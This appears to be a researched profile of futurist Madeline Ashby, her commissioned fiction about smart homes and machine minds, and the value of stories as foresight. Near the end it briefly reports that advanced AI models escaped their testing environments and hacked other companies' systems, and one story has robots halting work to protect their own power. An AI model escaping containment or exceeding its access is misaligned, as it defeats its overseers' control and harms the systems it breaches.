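Ashby said in a 2019 Slate interview, *Sci-Fi Authors Charlie Jane Anders and Madeline Ashby on Imagining the Future*, that she was writing more scenarios and science fiction prototypes for clients than short stories of her own. She began this work as a foresight student, when Cory Doctorow helped her get work at Intel Labs with the futurist Brian David Johnson and the anthropologist Genevieve Bell. Her later clients include the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

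### How she works

Ashby writes on her website, "I don't predict the future." She also rejects a comparison with Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Asimov's *Foundation* who calculates the course of history. She says Seldon's work is quantitative, while hers is qualitative and deals with how people behave and why.

She looks for signals and drivers of change in areas that others have overlooked. A signal is a small present-day sign of a possible change, such as an odd new product, and a driver is a large force behind many changes, such as an ageing population. Sometimes she also studies a client's internal data or talks to outside experts, as she did with people at NASA for "Death on Mars", a story for Arizona State University. She then sets out several possible futures, and the client considers how ready it is for each. The fiction shows clients what it would be like to live in one of these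 futures, which she calls seeing it "at human scale".

Ashby told Slate that some clients send her a huge document about a product already in development, while others ask for something as broad as a story about a world without antibiotics. Either way, she wants to know how people would really interact with the thing and what they might use it for. Her favourite request is for a story about the worst that can happen. She said clients don't often ask for this, but they get the best results when they do. The conversation then turned to whom it would be worst for.

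### The front door in "Domestic Violence"

In "Domestic Violence", which Slate published in March 2018, a woman's husband has apparently programmed their front door to stay locked until she does the chicken dance. The reader never sees this happen. The story follows the woman's colleague, whom Ashby describes in *New fiction* as the chief of staff at a Toronto tech startup. The woman tells this colleague, "I'm sorry; I had some trouble getting out of the house."

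All of this can happen with a lock that works properly, because it opens for whoever meets the conditions its owner has set. The makers of such a product presumably picture a household as one customer and overlook the wife, who may have to live with settings that someone else controls.

In *The Complicated Relationship Between Abuse and Tech*, a lawyer at the National Network to End Domestic Violence responds to the story by describing how the husband harms his wife. She misses work and can't concentrate when she is there, so she may lose her job, which would leave her more isolated and more dependent on him. He has done this without saying a word or physically injuring her. The lack of injury matters because, in the lawyer's experience, victims are much more likely to get help after a physical assault than after stalking, surveillance or harassment.

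Three months after the story came out, the New York Times reported that abusers were using smart home devices against their partners. The lawyer's organisation was already getting constant calls about similar surveillance and control, so the story didn't really predict the problem, though the lawyer feared that Ashby's particular scenario was "not far away". Ashby had shown a problem that specialists knew well to readers who might design or buy smart locks.

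The chief of staff eventually uses technology to take revenge on violent people. The lawyer takes some comfort in knowing that victims can use many of the same tools as their abusers, but hopes society will take abuse seriously before a "digital arms race" expands. The lawyer also argues that designers have a moral duty to consider how a partner might misuse their products, which manufacturers could do without waiting for society to change.

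### Other stories about clever machines

"Domestic Violence" grew out of an earlier commission. In 2013 the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit forecasting think tank, asked six science fiction writers to portray daily life in a world where humans have unprecedented control over matter, according to MetaFilter's *The Age of Networked Matter* (2013). Ashby's contribution, *Social Services* (2013), opens with a woman called Lena asking Social Services for her own office. Social Services appears in a "magic mirror" as a woman who moves her eyes this way and that to show that it is thinking. Ashby based the story on Shirley Jackson's *The Haunting of Hill House*, and noticed that the other writers had also written haunted house stories of a sort. This led her to think about darker uses of smart homes, the obvious one being abuse.

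In "Domestic Violence" a man uses a machine to control somebody, but in "The Chair", which Nature published in 2009, the machine has wishes of its own. Ashby told Locus that the story is about a person who is "definitely not Stephen Hawking" and whose entire existence is taken over by the AI in their attendant devices. This person persuades a space agency to send them off somewhere, but it is the device that wants to travel. This nearly reverses Javier's situation, because here nobody can be sure what the human really wants.

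In *Tierra y libertad*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2018, robots that harvest pistachios on nearly a hundred thousand acres of California stop working when the trees are full. Dash, an investigator whose agency reports to the United Nations, comes to find out whether they have developed a mind. She tests a copy of their software on simulated injuries, floods, explosives and nuclear war, and it keeps harvesting through all of them. Then she finds that the simulations have frozen at a date exactly a year after the real machines stopped.

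Dash works out that the robots are waiting for the air to clear to protect their power supply. They run on solar energy, and the farm is parched because it hasn't rained for months and the owner has diverted the river. Shaking the trees would raise dust, which would settle on the solar panels. The robots' batteries also wear out faster when they run low, and the manufacturer isn't replacing them because it hopes to create demand for its new design.

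Dash concludes that the farm is exploiting a new consciousness and calls this "effectively child slave labor". But she has an empathy disorder that makes her see motives in things that shouldn't have any, so the reader has some reason to doubt her. If she is right, her agency's solution hardly frees the consciousness, since she takes a copy away for study and the client wipes the original. Dash also tells a salesman that a machine intelligence would have as much reason to care about humans as a cancer cell has to care about a lung. She says this to needle a man she dislikes, and it isn't evidence of what Ashby expects from AI.

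### What she has said about real technology

Ashby's direct statements are milder than her plots. In early 2016, PSTD asked her about the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that robots become disturbing when they look almost human. She thought humans had become good at noticing subtle differences because these can reveal that someone is ill or about to attack. Still, she expected the reaction to become "more malleable" as humanlike interfaces grew more common. She said no one cared that the voice assistants Siri and Cortana weren't human, or that algorithms decided people's day trades and traffic flows.

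Her examples support only part of this. Siri has no face and a trading algorithm doesn't resemble a person, so neither tests Mori's idea well, which is about machines that look and move like people. The examples do suggest that people will let software make decisions for them when it stays in the background. Ashby didn't say whether she thought this was good.

She is more openly critical of the people who sell the future. She told PSTD that *Company Town* was "a big critique of corporate Singulitarianism", then added that it at least poked fun at that kind of thinking. Singularitarians (the usual spelling) expect machines to overtake human intelligence and transform human life soon afterwards. In the novel, a floating city is bought by a company whose heir is getting death threats from the future. His bodyguard, Go Jung-hwa, used to protect members of the sex workers' union. To guard him,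 she has to return to the high school she dropped out of, while "posthuman nightmares" try to kill them both.

Ashby has also made fun of the life-extension movement. In a remark to The Atlantic that Longreads reprinted, she said that living forever only works for "a rich vampire from an Anne Rice novel", meaning somebody with compound interest. Her objection here is about money, and she leaves open whether the technology could work.

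*Glass Houses* (2024) is again about a smart home and a woman who works for a Toronto tech company. Cory Doctorow describes the setup in full in Pluralistic's *Madeline Ashby's 'Glass Houses'*, though he is hardly neutral, since he published her first story and joined her book tour. The company, Wuv, sells software that works out what people are feeling from their bodies, voices and gadgets. The heroine, Kristen, is its Chief Emotional Manager, and her job is mostly to look after its billionaire founder. When their plane crashes on an island, the survivors shelter in a black glass house that is hard to enter and even harder to leave. Kristen has reason to distrust such houses, because her parents died when her father's cryptocurrency machines caught fire and the home's connected system didn't alert him in time.

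The week before the novel came out, Ashby explained some of the thinking behind it in *Use the Corkscrew*. She argued that the way we compute affects how we categorize, which affects what we value. Her main example was punch cards. IBM's German subsidiary provided the technology for two Nazi government censuses, and the same technology made the internment of Japanese Americans possible. She had written an undergraduate thesis on part of this history, which left her with "a deep suspicion" of categorizing and ranking. She thought this was probably why she wrote a novel about a startup that turns emotions into currency.

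The history is a good reason to worry about who holds the data, but it is weaker support for Ashby's larger claim that people became less tolerant of ambiguity in public debate because "we started computing". Punch cards helped governments find people faster, but those governments had already decided to persecute them.

Searches found no statement from 2025 or 2026 in which Ashby takes a position on generative AI, AI risk or regulation. Safarik and Lindsay (2025) interviewed her that April for *Glass Houses*, an episode of their podcast. The episode notes list AI's tendency to generate from the average of everything on the internet, and bot boyfriends and girlfriends replacing dating apps, but not who raised these subjects or what Ashby thinks of them.

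Her policy work doesn't settle the matter either. New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018) lists her as an adviser to a project that planned to classify the AIs in science fiction, hold a workshop for writers and policy experts, and publish new stories and essays. The university's Center for Science and the Imagination links the project to an event on algorithmic justice. According to the SNF Paideia Program's *Stories of Algorithmic Justice*, the event presented three commissioned stories about AI that counters human bias instead of repeating it. Ashby's advisory role suggests that she thinks fiction is useful to policymakers, but it doesn't show which policies she would choose.

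### The case for and against stories as foresight

Ed Finn, who founded the centre, calls science fiction one of the best tools for "inclusive, engaging conversations about science and technology policy" in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. "Domestic Violence" supports his claim. The specification for a smart lock can describe every function without mentioning who lives in the house, but a writer has to put people in the house and decide which of them controls the door. Clients have told Ashby they value her stories for showing uses that designers may have ignored.

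One reader who commented on Ashby's *Social Services* liked the story but suspected that bleak futures discourage people from thinking about what is coming, so that they later embrace the technology uncritically. Ashby's method doesn't have to be bleak, since she describes her job as helping people talk about "the futures they'd like to have". Her published stories are mostly dark, though, and her favourite question makes that likely.

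A more serious limitation is that stories don't show how likely an event is. A company that reads "Domestic Violence" learns how a lock could trap somebody, but not whether this will happen in one home in a thousand or one in a million. A good writer can make a rare danger seem as real as a common one. Writing several scenarios keeps a client from fixing on one, but the client needs other evidence, such as the calls that the lawyer's organisation receives, to decide which deserves money and attention.

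Finn's remarks show how hard that decision can be. When AI Policy Futures began in 2018, he warned that people who spend all their time "looking over our shoulders for killer robots" would fail to look for outcomes they might want. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) begins with advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that escaped their secure testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems. These models aren't killer robots, and it was still reasonable to want better stories, but machines escaping human control no longer look like a distraction from the real issues.

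The stories' influence is also hard to judge. Anders told Slate that she saw plenty of lip service to science fiction in public policy but little deep consideration of it. Ashby had noticed more organisations using it to improve discussion of a particular subject, but she had once written a story that only six people ever saw. When PSTD asked which new technologies had recently awed or terrified her, she replied that she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. A confidential story may still change a product if it reaches the right people. But outsiders can't compare such stories with what happened later, so they can't know whether "Domestic Violence" is typical of her foresight or an unusually good example.
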